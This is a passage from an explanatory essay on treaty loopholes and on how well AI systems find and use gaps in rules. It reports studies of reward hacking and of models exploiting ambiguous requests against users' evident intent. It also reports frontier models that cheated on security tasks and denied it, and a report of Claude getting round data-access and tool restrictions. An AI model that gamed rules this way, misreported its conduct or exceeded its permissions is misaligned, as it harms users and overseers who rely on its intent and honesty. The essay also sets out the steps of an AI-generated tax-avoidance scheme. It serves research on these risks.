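| Systems using new technology | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on land | Tests allowed, deployment banned unless the parties amend the treaty | The same |
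| In space, in the air, at sea or mobile on land | Tests and deployment banned | Tests allowed, deployment banned unless the parties amend the treaty |

The traditional reading is better. "Currently" implies that the list of components could change while the definition stayed the same. Statement D also has a use under this reading, because it stops the parties from deploying fixed land-based lasers, which they were free to test. And a treaty meant to prevent nationwide missile defences would have made little sense if it let both sides perfect them in orbit. Still, the broad reading was not absurd, and the drafters could have avoided the dispute by adding "or any future substitute" to Article II.

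Sofaer also relied on the secret negotiating record. He argued that the American delegates had wanted to ban tests of new kinds of mobile and space-based defence, but that the Soviets had never clearly agreed. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, and most of its surviving members rejected the new reading, but Nitze, another member, accepted it. By 1985 the Soviet government itself insisted that the treaty banned these tests, while the administration claimed that the Soviets had never agreed to the ban.

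The Senate objected partly because it had approved the treaty in 1972 after officials testified about what it banned. If a later president could discard that testimony, the Senate could not know what it was approving. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, read the negotiating record and reported his findings in speeches in March 1987. He found some ambiguity, but concluded that the 1972 testimony, both countries' conduct since then and most of the negotiating record supported the traditional reading. His approach was close to the one in the United Nations convention. Article 31 counts later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning, and Article 32 allows the use of preparatory work to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

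At the end of 1987, Congress barred spending on tests that the traditional reading forbade. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added the condition that the United States would interpret that treaty according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time.

The administration never carried out a test that depended on the broad reading. After protests from allies and Congress, Secretary of State George Shultz promised within days of McFarlane's broadcast that SDI would keep to the traditional limits, though he maintained that the broad reading was legally justified. The Clinton administration dropped the broad reading in 1993. When the United States later wanted to build wider missile defences, it used the treaty's withdrawal clause and left in June 2002.

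### What made appeals to purpose work?

It mattered most whether a body with authority over the party decided the question. The Canadian courts had that authority, and so did the ICJ in the whaling case, at least until Japan narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The US Senate was not neutral, but it could read the secret record, and Congress could cut off funding. But this restrained only the US government. The Soviet Union had no comparable body, and nobody outside the two countries could have enforced the traditional reading on either.

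Whoever judges a dispute also needs a record that both sides recognise. The 1972 testimony was useful because officials gave it before anyone knew which reading would suit them. SALT II's non-circumvention clause had no such record, because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about it before they signed and each could cite its own view from that time.

When no judge can rule on an agreement, compliance depends mostly on whether the parties still want it. A government that has lost interest can usually find a reading of the text that suits it. Podvig and Woolf conclude from their cases that the parties' commitment to arms control mattered more than technical questions. A government that values a treaty may respect its purpose without being forced to, which is probably part of why Shultz promised to keep to the traditional limits.

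Critics of broad clauses object that they make such quarrels worse, because almost any unwelcome act can count as bad faith. The exchange of early 1984 partly supports this objection. The Soviet note contained about 20 charges. One was that the United States sought "military superiority", contrary to a statement of principles mentioned in SALT II's preamble. Another was that American plans for a second new type of intercontinental missile did not accord with the "tasks of limiting strategic arms". The United States relied on the treaty's exact terms, replying that SALT II limited flight tests and that the second missile was still being designed.

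A year later the roles were reversed, and Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type of missile, the SS-25. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that Moscow said it was only modernising an old missile, the SS-13, in strict accordance with the treaty, and accused the United States of gradually "crawling" out of SALT II. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty's limits, and gave Soviet violations as one reason.

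Yet most of the Soviet charges in 1984 concerned fairly specific rules, such as those on radars, covers over missile silos and the size of nuclear tests. Governments that distrust each other can quarrel over precise limits too. But when the Soviet Union complained about silo covers in the 1970s, the United States could respond by modifying them and later removing them. It had no similar way to disprove a charge that it was seeking superiority.

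## How good are AI systems at finding loopholes?

Lawyers, engineers and officials found the loopholes in the treaties on warships, missiles and whaling. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of this work by reading a set of rules and proposing ways around it. Several research teams have measured how well they do this.

The experiments test different abilities. In some, researchers ask a model to look for a flaw in a law. In others, they reward a model for getting a good result under a set of rules, and it finds a gap without anyone mentioning one. A few test whether a model will use a gap even when it can tell what the rule's writer meant. Success at one is weak evidence about the others, since a model that can find a gap may still choose not to use it.

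### Reward hacking and rules

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule called a reward function grades each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers intended the score to measure. For example, models that learn from human ratings can become flattering and long-winded, and models that learn from automatic checks can learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

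The Russian plants that apparently made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it did much the same.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules and reward functions are generally alike. Both attach consequences to measurable things, with thresholds and exceptions, and both leave part of their purpose unstated. The naval treaties' 10,000-ton limit fits this description, since it rewarded designers for every ton they could move outside the definition of displacement. But a computer applies a reward function exactly as written, while a judge or a rival government can look past the wording of a rule, so a plan that scores well in training might still fail in court.

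### Finding gaps under optimisation

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules whose loopholes the authorities later tried to close, such as American rules on bankruptcy and on share trading by company insiders. The team removed the fixes from these rules and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems are invented but realistic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance.

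The main experiment used Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each rule system, training went like this:

1. The model reads the rules, its role in the story, the scoring criteria and any fixes added so far. It does not see which actions the simulator recognises or how the simulated world responds to them.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary language.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score.
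4. A plan that breaks one of the fixes earns nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like the successful ones.
6. Gemini writes a new fix for each successful exploit, and the fix goes into the rules for the next round.

Ten rounds gave 60 plans for each rule system. On the real rules, the model found the loopholes behind 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes (recall), and 90.85 per cent of its strategies matched one of those fixes (precision). Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, only to score as highly as possible.

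The team also ran three kinds of search that used the same number of plans but did not train the model:

| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented realistic rules | Recall, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Separate attempts, no fixes added | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts, with fixes added | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
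| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

These figures suggest that training had a modest effect, although Liu and colleagues stress it. Without any training, the same model found more than half of the historical loopholes in 60 separate attempts, and on the invented rules training was not the best-performing method. The model apparently had most of the skill from the start, and repeatedly asking it for a high-scoring plan was enough to bring it out. Training may still build a more general skill. Models trained on the real rules beat models trained directly on the invented ones by more than 15 percentage points, although that figure comes from the best of several saved versions.

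Memory probably explains part of the result on the real rules, because news reports and internet forums had discussed these loopholes and language models learn from such text. In a case about airline fares, the model recommended "hidden city" ticketing by name, the practice of booking a cheap flight with a connection and getting off at the connecting airport. But memory does not easily explain the results in the fictional worlds, where every method found at least half of the loopholes the researchers had planted.

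The result also held when the team repeated the training with four other open models, two from the Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. These models found between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical loopholes. The smallest had about four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

### Penalties, refusals and self-criticism

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to stop the behaviour, including changing the size of the penalties in each rule system, such as losing 100 points if a social media platform suspends the account. They varied the penalties from zero to 20 times their normal size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but even at 20 times the normal size, the model found most of the historical loopholes. This makes sense if a penalty applies only to conduct that breaks the wording of a rule, because a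 plan that exploits a loophole stays within the wording.

Changes to the training also had little effect. On three of the real rule systems, the model found 70 per cent of the loopholes with no defence and 57 per cent with the strongest defence, which made its plans less varied.

The researchers then asked the model to judge its own strategies, and on average it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. It was better at recognising exploits described in openly legal or ethical terms than exploits that relied on procedural ambiguity. The model often refused when the researchers bluntly told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high score under the same rules. A safeguard that reacts to the wording of a request will therefore miss much of this behaviour.

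### The drug patent case

One of the real rule systems comes from the Hatch–Waxman Act, the 1984 US law on generic drugs. If the maker of a branded drug sues a company that wants to sell a generic copy, the regulator must normally wait up to 30 months before approving the copy. Brand-name companies found that they could restart the wait by adding more patents.

This was the first loophole to prompt a fix in the simulation. The fix allowed only one 30-month wait, a limit that Congress set in 2003. The next fixes limited deals in which a brand-name company pays a rival to delay its copy, a practice that the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later fixes capped the extra protection that companies can get from reformulating a drug, and restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version before copies of the old one arrive. Bills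 in Congress would restrict product hopping and some patent lawsuits, but none has become law.

The simulation followed the order of the real reforms and then went on to proposals that Congress has not adopted. The match is striking, but the model could have read about all of these practices and may simply have started with the most familiar one. Liu and colleagues call the matching order "a tendency rather than a guarantee".

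In a separate run, the team extended training on this case from 10 to 100 rounds. The model found 64 distinct loopholes, and the simulation added 58 fixes. The model got its best score in round 12 but kept finding new loopholes after that. Many later plans kept the same scheme and changed its description to fit the latest fix. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fixes, which often blocked whatever had earned points but left the underlying method available. A person writing amendments could make the same mistake. Japan, for example, responded to the whaling judgment partly by matching its catch to its plan.

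### How far to trust the simulation

SocioHack has no real regulators, courts or competitors, so an exploit counted as successful if a simulator rewarded it. AI also did much of the judging. Gemini decided whether a strategy matched a historical fix, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. That is reassuring, but the task was not clear-cut, as the first two annotators agreed with each other on only 83 pairs.

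Broad plans may also have raised the score. The airline plan combined so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten real fixes. A traveller could use such a plan, but it is less impressive than nine separate discoveries.

To check whether the model was exploiting the simulator instead of the rules, the researchers also showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It answered correctly 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This is some evidence that it had not learned the simulator's quirks, but not proof, because training can teach a model to produce plans that score well without teaching it to predict the scores.

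The team tested only small and medium-sized open models, not the leading commercial ones or agents that can search the web and use software. More capable systems would probably do better, so the 61 per cent is best read as a result for weak models in a simplified world.

### Finding gaps on request

Lawyers have set harder tests, in which the model has to find a flaw in the text of an actual law. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) takes its title from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that a program's maker does not yet know about. The paper uses the term for a newly discovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption immediately, without a court case or new legislation, and takes weeks or months to repair.

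Their main example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but many members had not realised that another country's law made them citizens there. The discovery unseated the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and caused about 18 months of disruption. Finding the problem required working out how one legal text interacts with another, which is similar to the skill needed to find loopholes. It was not a loophole in the usual sense, since nobody was trying to get round the rule.

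To test that skill, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to make small, plausible changes to existing laws that would stop an important part from working. In one puzzle, a lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions. The new definitions still read naturally, but tracing them through the rest of the law showed that it now allowed conduct it should have banned. The model had to find the flaw and explain why it mattered.

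The six models, all from 2025, did badly. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10 per cent, give or take 13.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o3 solved 6.7 per cent. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the later journal version of the study, which used nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. The success rate was zero on four puzzles and ranged from 3 to 30 per cent on the other five. The models had no web search or other tools.

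Nine puzzles are too few to rank the models reliably. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different but genuine flaw would get no credit. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better but gave no scores for lawyers on the same puzzles, so it is hard to judge how poor a score of 10 per cent is.

### An AI-generated tax strategy

Models have had more success with tax law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax, 29 of them from the tax authority's list of suspect transactions. Each model received the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to propose a strategy. A tax lawyer graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced fully working strategies in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in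 seven.

One of o1-preview's answers appears to have been new. It uses a shared investment fund and a pair of opposite bets, one of which must lose about as much as the other gains:

1. The taxpayer starts as the largest participant in the fund, which makes both bets.
2. The fund closes the losing bet, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
3. The other participants put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share.
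4. The fund closes the winning bet in the same tax year, and most of the gain goes to the others.

Suppose the fund loses $100 on one bet and gains $100 on another, and the taxpayer's share is 90 per cent of the loss but 10 per cent of the gain. The taxpayer reports a loss of $90 and a gain of only $10, although the fund broke even. Closing both bets in the same tax year avoids the restrictions Congress placed on such pairs.

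The researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier version of the strategy. In a follow-up article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), they called it the first publicly disclosed tax strategy generated by a language model, but added that it was "probably a loser in court". This is compatible with the lawyer's grade, which was based on the legal texts in the prompt. American courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose apart from saving tax, so the gap the model found in the wording might not survive a legal challenge.

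The researchers had also made the task easier by supplying the relevant legal texts, which a human adviser would first have to find among hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law.

Models were worse at telling good strategies from bad ones. The team changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether the altered scheme was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. Anyone using these models to look for loopholes would therefore have needed an expert to discard the failures. That is a smaller obstacle for a government or a large company than for most individuals, and it matters less if one good idea justifies checking many bad ones.

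### What newer models can do

AI companies have since replaced all of these models. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately models calculate American taxes and benefits for 100 households. On 30 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 95.0 per cent of the amounts exactly right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.7 per cent. These models can apply complicated rules, but applying a rule is easier than noticing what it leaves out.

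A benchmark from the data company Surge AI comes closer to testing the second skill. *AIは税務の「答え」だけでなく、「何を調べるべきか」まで担えるのか* ("Can AI handle not just tax 'answers' but also 'what to look into'?"; technews, 2026) describes its 50 realistic tax jobs, which have messy and sometimes contradictory records. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed only 10.8 per cent of them to the required standard. A job needed 95 per cent of the marks to meet that standard, so many of the failures may have been nearly right.

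Models often missed issues that the client had not raised. In one job, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 rather than January 2027 would change her tax. Either date qualifies for a tax exemption, but she would lose it if she sold after about August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. OpenAI's Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found it every time. In another job, about a separating couple, Astra usually identified the need to check whether they were legally married, and Opus never did. A loophole is also an issue that nobody has raised, so these results suggest that finding one still depends a good deal on the model and the case.

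*EADC* (2026), a September benchmark, tested how well 24 models detect legal risks that are not obvious from a request. Most did poorly, but the most advanced models again stood out. No open model did better than human legal experts.

None of these benchmarks measures loophole finding directly. They suggest that the leading models of late 2026 would do considerably better on the 2025 tests than the models originally tested, but they don't show how much better.

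Tools other than language models could also find loopholes. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares the problem to checking software. Microsoft used a program called a model checker to find faults in the Windows software that controls printers and graphics cards before releasing it. Shapiro argues that machines that apply rules more strictly than the people who wrote them did can find loopholes before lawyers do. But somebody must first translate the law into a form a computer can process, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe as laborious even for a few sections of the tax code. Language models could reduce this work, but a mistake in translation would produce loopholes that the real law does not have.

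The same search can help the people who write rules. Liu and colleagues suggest running it on a rule before it takes effect, and Diakopoulos wants governments to scan both existing laws and new drafts. *can we rely on law*, a LessWrong forum post replying to the SocioHack study, expresses optimism that legal remedies can keep up with AI if institutions prepare for it. But it warns that these remedies are slow, which would matter most if one party were far better than the others at finding gaps.

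These tests mostly use domestic rules, so the results may not apply to treaties. Many treaty gaps, such as SALT I's lack of a limit on warheads, were easy to see, and the hard part was building the weapons to exploit those gaps. Skill at reading legal texts would help more with gaps the drafters had not noticed.

### Choosing to use a gap

A model might use a loophole only because it misunderstood the request. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. The researchers told a model that it owned several objects, such as gold rings, and should keep as many as possible, but had to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving one is arguably compliance, although anyone who asks for "some gold rings" wants more than one.

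Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single item in 318 of 480 trials, about two-thirds. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one. When the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, both models correctly answered "more than one" every time. Both kept giving one item even when they had 10,000. The price also made little difference, though the researchers would expect people to be more generous with cheap things.

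Other models understood the request just as well but did not exploit the loophole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models generally gave more than one item. So did smaller models trained on the outputs of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although the smallest of these often misunderstood what the user wanted.

The results changed with the type of ambiguity. In a card game, the researchers used rules of the form "A and B or C", which a player can read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". They also swapped the payoffs, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been generous with the rings, switched to the more profitable reading more often than any other commercial model tested, though it still missed many chances to do so. In one case it worked out that its card earned 10 points, then looked for another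 valid reading and claimed 90.

A version about tax law gave similar results but is harder to interpret, because many models judged that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, sometimes on the grounds that high rates hurt the economy. When such a model picks the lower rate, it is not knowingly acting against the government's wishes.

In these experiments, the researchers gave the models a motive by telling them to keep as much as they could or to get the best result. The models therefore had to choose between two instructions, and they followed the clear goal over the user's vague request. Developers may want a model to bargain hard for its user in some settings, so the behaviour is not always a fault.

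Newer models show the same problem in more realistic work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks and found that all five cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating may mean breaking a rule outright, so these results are better evidence about models' willingness to cheat than about their skill at finding loopholes.

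Similar behaviour has occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on access to data, got past limits in one of its own tools or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered the cases much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

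Some of these actions were closer to violations than to loopholes, but getting past the tool's limits is better described as circumvention. Whatever Claude had learned in training about respecting the intent of a restriction did not prevent these cases. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations rather than relying on clearer instructions alone.

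## What changes when one party is much better at finding gaps?

The governments that negotiated limits on warships and missiles had lawyers and engineers of roughly similar ability. Each side usually knew about the important gaps, and sometimes both used the same one, as the superpowers did when they put multiple warheads on their missiles. A party far better at searching the text could find gaps nobody else had noticed.

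### A simple model

Suppose a draft treaty has N gaps. The drafters close each one with probability d, and the other party finds each remaining gap with probability s. The chance that a given gap survives the drafting and the other party then finds it is (1 − d)s. If the gaps are independent of each other, the chance that the other party finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − (1 − d)s)^N

The figures below are only an illustration, since the values of d and s for real treaties are unknown. They assume 50 gaps.

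| Drafters' chance of closing each gap (d) | Other party's chance of finding each remaining gap (s) | Gaps left, on average | Chance that the other party finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 5 | About 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | About 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 22% |
| 0.996 | 0.5 | 0.2 | About 10% |

The drafters do equally good work in the first two rows, but a text that was fairly safe against a weak searcher almost certainly fails against a strong one. Giving the drafters better tools restores much of the lost safety. To restore all of it, the drafters would have to miss only one gap in 250 instead of one in ten.

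Real gaps are not independent. One bad definition can open several at once, and a team that misunderstands a technology will miss every gap that depends on it. Suppose half of all drafting teams close every gap and the other half close only 80 per cent. The average share closed is still 90 per cent, but a party with s = 0.5 finds at least one gap in about 50 per cent of treaties instead of 92 per cent. It finds an average of five gaps in each badly drafted treaty.

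The drafters and the other party may also make related mistakes. The gaps that survive drafting are probably the hardest to see, which lowers s. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents with legal roles to run on a handful of underlying models, so their actions could be highly correlated. If both sides used the same model, they would tend to overlook the same gaps, which would protect the drafters. But a rival with a better model might find the gaps that the drafters' model had missed.

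The calculation also assumes that every gap is an oversight. A search tool would not have closed a gap that the parties knew about and left open, such as SALT I's lack of a limit on warheads.

Early evidence suggests that AI can find mistakes in real law that officials have missed. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to search German regulations. Germany's constitution requires a regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision outside the cited authority is void. In July 2026 the government amended a regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's papers confidential. The power to do this is in subsection 1a of the relevant law, but the amendment cites only subsection 1, so the confidentiality rule may be void.

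Ringe and Folkerts report many flaws that, as far as they know, no one had recorded before. A missing citation is a much simpler flaw than most treaty loopholes. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) says such work is still in its early stages but is "definitely something that's coming".

### What people rely on when a contract is silent

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. It compares a reward function to a contract because both specify what an agent will be rewarded for and neither can cover every circumstance. Limited foresight and drafting costs leave gaps in contracts, as they do in treaties. The paper also points out that nobody can enforce a term that depends on unverifiable facts.

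A party may also keep quiet about a case the treaty doesn't cover for strategic reasons, because raising it would reveal something valuable. The Soviet refusal to define a "heavy" missile in 1972 was probably an example.

To illustrate the problem, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only the boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract walks around the vase. The worker understands that the contract has an implied term against breaking things, and that ignoring it could lead to a fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

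People can sign incomplete contracts because they expect shared norms and courts to fill the gaps. *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes a similar point about standards such as "reasonable", which let a court deal with situations the parties never discussed.

An AI may not share these norms or fear these penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They suggest building AI that predicts what a community would condemn and counts that as a loss.

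Prediction now looks like the easier half of that proposal. In the experiment with gold rings, two models correctly predicted what the user wanted but still gave less. Kolt explains the missing half with two ideas from legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys the law only to avoid punishment. H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view", using the law as a standard for judging their own conduct.

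An AI of Hart's kind might respect the spirit of a rule even when nobody was checking. Kolt considers it an open question whether researchers can build one, partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts in the tests that measure their behaviour.

The theory fits some AI systems better than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it pursues its stated reward at the expense of what people want, as in ordinary reward hacking. A "strongly strategic" system could also rewrite its rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people. A bargain with such a system would be more like a treaty between rivals than a contract with an employee.

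### Which restraints on states would still work?

States usually have no court to fill the gaps in their treaties either, but other things restrain them. Most of these restraints still apply when a state uses a far more capable AI, so treaty history is a better guide to that case than to a bargain with the AI itself.

| Restraint | A state uses the AI | The AI is the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Similar skill on both sides | Lost until rivals catch up | Lost |
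| Slow weapons programmes | Mostly survives | Survives only where the AI needs physical equipment |
| Retaliation in kind | Survives | Doubtful |
| Repeated dealings | Survives | Depends on the AI's goals and prospects |
| Officials who may object or leak | Weaker | Mostly lost |

A state's lead in finding loopholes could be short. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. But the next month, Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a publicly available OpenAI model comparable. Another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Skill at finding loopholes in treaties might spread as quickly, although even a brief lead during negotiations could leave a gap in the text for decades. If the other party is an AI more capable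 than any tool the drafters have, they cannot catch up.

Slow weapons programmes give other states time to respond. The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked. A state that uses AI to find a gap in an arms treaty still has to build the weapon, though AI may shorten the design work. This delay doesn't exist if the conduct is digital, or if a legal flaw takes effect as soon as someone discovers it, as in Australia's citizenship crisis. An AI might achieve many of its goals through software alone, but it would still need chips and electricity.

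Retaliation does not require proof of a violation. The escalator clauses of 1936 let navies respond to an outsider's oversized ships, whether or not the outsider had broken a promise. A state can face this kind of response however good its AI is. The nearest equivalents for an AI would be shutting it down, retraining it or taking away its resources.

Kolt gives three reasons to doubt that such sanctions would work:

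- Developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them money.
- People may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are.
- The threat may not deter an AI whose motives differ from those of people and companies.

The second reason does not seem to apply yet, because Anthropic could cut off Claude's web access in its internal evaluations when it needed to.

Repeated dealings restrain a state that expects to need its partners later. Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because he wanted the START arms reduction treaty. Companies replace AI models quickly, and a model might have little reason to protect its reputation if it expected to be replaced or to become powerful enough to do without human cooperation.

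*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents on negotiating contracts and then carrying them out. The agents left out contingencies that the contracts could have covered, and they broke contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes one such incentive. After a verified breach, the offending agent's trading partners would each restrict their dealings with it in proportion to the breach until it made amends. But according to the paper, nobody knows whether disapproval from other AI agents changes an agent's later conduct.

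Officials have also restrained their own governments. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and former American negotiators publicly rejected the new reading of the ABM Treaty. A government that uses AI to search for loopholes involves fewer people who might object, although building anything large still takes many people. Copies of a single AI model would probably have much the same dispositions, so one copy would be less likely to expose the others. Developers can at least record what a model does and read its written reasoning, which is more access than governments usually have to a rival's ministries.

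### Searching the draft before signature

Drafters can use AI too, and because they go first, they can search a text in private, fix what they find and search again before anyone is bound. Mozilla set an encouraging precedent in software when it used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* predicts that AI will eventually favour software's defenders over its attackers. An AI check of citations could have caught the German error before the amendment took effect.

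*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that looks for loopholes in a formal version of tax law. Simulated taxpayers try the actions the law allows, and unusually profitable combinations point to possible avoidance schemes. Users can enter several interpretations of the same rule, which would suit treaties, since governments often disagree about what a text means. The paper argues that, with enough computing power, public bodies or outside groups could test every new law this way.

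Experts would still have to check the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to grade AI-generated tax strategies and compared the grades with a tax lawyer's. The best rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Liu and colleagues also treat the loopholes their method finds as hypotheses for human experts to verify.

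A bigger obstacle for treaties is that every fix to a draft needs the other parties' agreement, whereas Mozilla can repair its own browser without asking its rivals. Each gap that a tool found would give negotiators another point to argue about. Each government would also run its own search and could keep quiet about any gap it hoped to use. AI would therefore raise d mainly for gaps that all the parties wanted to close.

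Drafters also stop looking for gaps when they sign, while the other party can keep looking with better tools for as long as the treaty lasts. In the model, if d is 0.99, raising s from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of a successful search from 22 to 39 per cent. The chance cannot go higher because no gaps are left in the other 61 per cent of cases, so careful drafting is worth the effort even against a perfect searcher.

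Drafters would also need to trust their tool. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to write law in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. Kolt warns that an AI with influence over its own rules could make them more lenient. Several Claude models have helped Anthropic write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, though at the company's invitation. The conflict of interest would be most serious if the drafters used the AI they were bargaining with.

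### How quickly can anyone repair the text?

Schneier is less optimistic about law than about software because, as he writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, companies can patch software in days, while a country generally takes years to amend its tax code. People who profit from a loophole also lobby to keep it. His example is carried interest, an American tax loophole that has survived for decades despite several administrations' attempts to close it.

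In a steady state, the number of known gaps open at any time equals the rate at which the other party finds them multiplied by the time each takes to close. Suppose the other party finds two usable gaps a year. If each takes eight years to close, as the gap for 10,000-ton cruisers did, 16 will be open at once. If each takes two weeks, there will usually be none. This assumes that new gaps keep turning up, as they did in SocioHack's cycle of patch and exploit.

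Some legal fixes are much faster. Schneier's earlier essay *Hacking the Tax Code* describes a 2017 US law that capped deductions for property taxes from 2018. Some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 property taxes early. Before the end of 2017, the IRS ruled that this was not allowed in most cases.

The same law contained a typing error that gave some families of dead soldiers surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress still had not corrected it when Schneier wrote. The tax authority could quickly interpret an unclear rule, but only Congress could change the text.

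Most treaties have no equivalent of the tax authority, and few have a procedure as quick as the Montreal Protocol's for adjustments. But governments can close a gap quickly before anyone has a stake in it, as the parties to the 1930 London naval treaty did with the word "category". Using AI to search for gaps in the first weeks after signature could therefore be more useful than running the same search five years later.

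The parties can also plan for gaps they cannot close. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that AI agents making a contract record each remaining assumption before signing, along with who is responsible for it and what will happen if it fails. The naval escalator clauses did something similar for the assumption that outsiders would not build larger ships.

### Broad prohibitions or detailed ones?

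Drafters can also give the other party less text to search. A ban on all poison gas, for example, leaves fewer gaps than rules about particular shells, gases and quantities. In the model, cutting the number of gaps from 50 to 5 reduces the chance of a successful search from 92 to about 23 per cent, even if d stays at 0.9. That is almost as much protection as raising d to 0.99.

But broad bans may forbid things the parties want to keep, which is probably why the 1899 gas declaration included the word "sole". The parties could go further and ban everything except a list of permitted uses. Anything the drafters forgot would then be forbidden, but useful new activities would have to wait until the parties agreed to add them to the list.

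Broad wording also leaves more room for argument about what it covers. Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) treated ambiguity as a near-term defence against AI, since most examples of AI exploiting rules came from games and simulations with precise rules and goals. This argument is now outdated, because language models can read ambiguous prose and exploit it.

Ambiguity can still deter a party that does not know whether its reading will be accepted. Ringe and Folkerts write that courts contain most legal exploits through interpretation. But this protection requires a judge, and a party better at finding favourable readings is probably also better at defending them.

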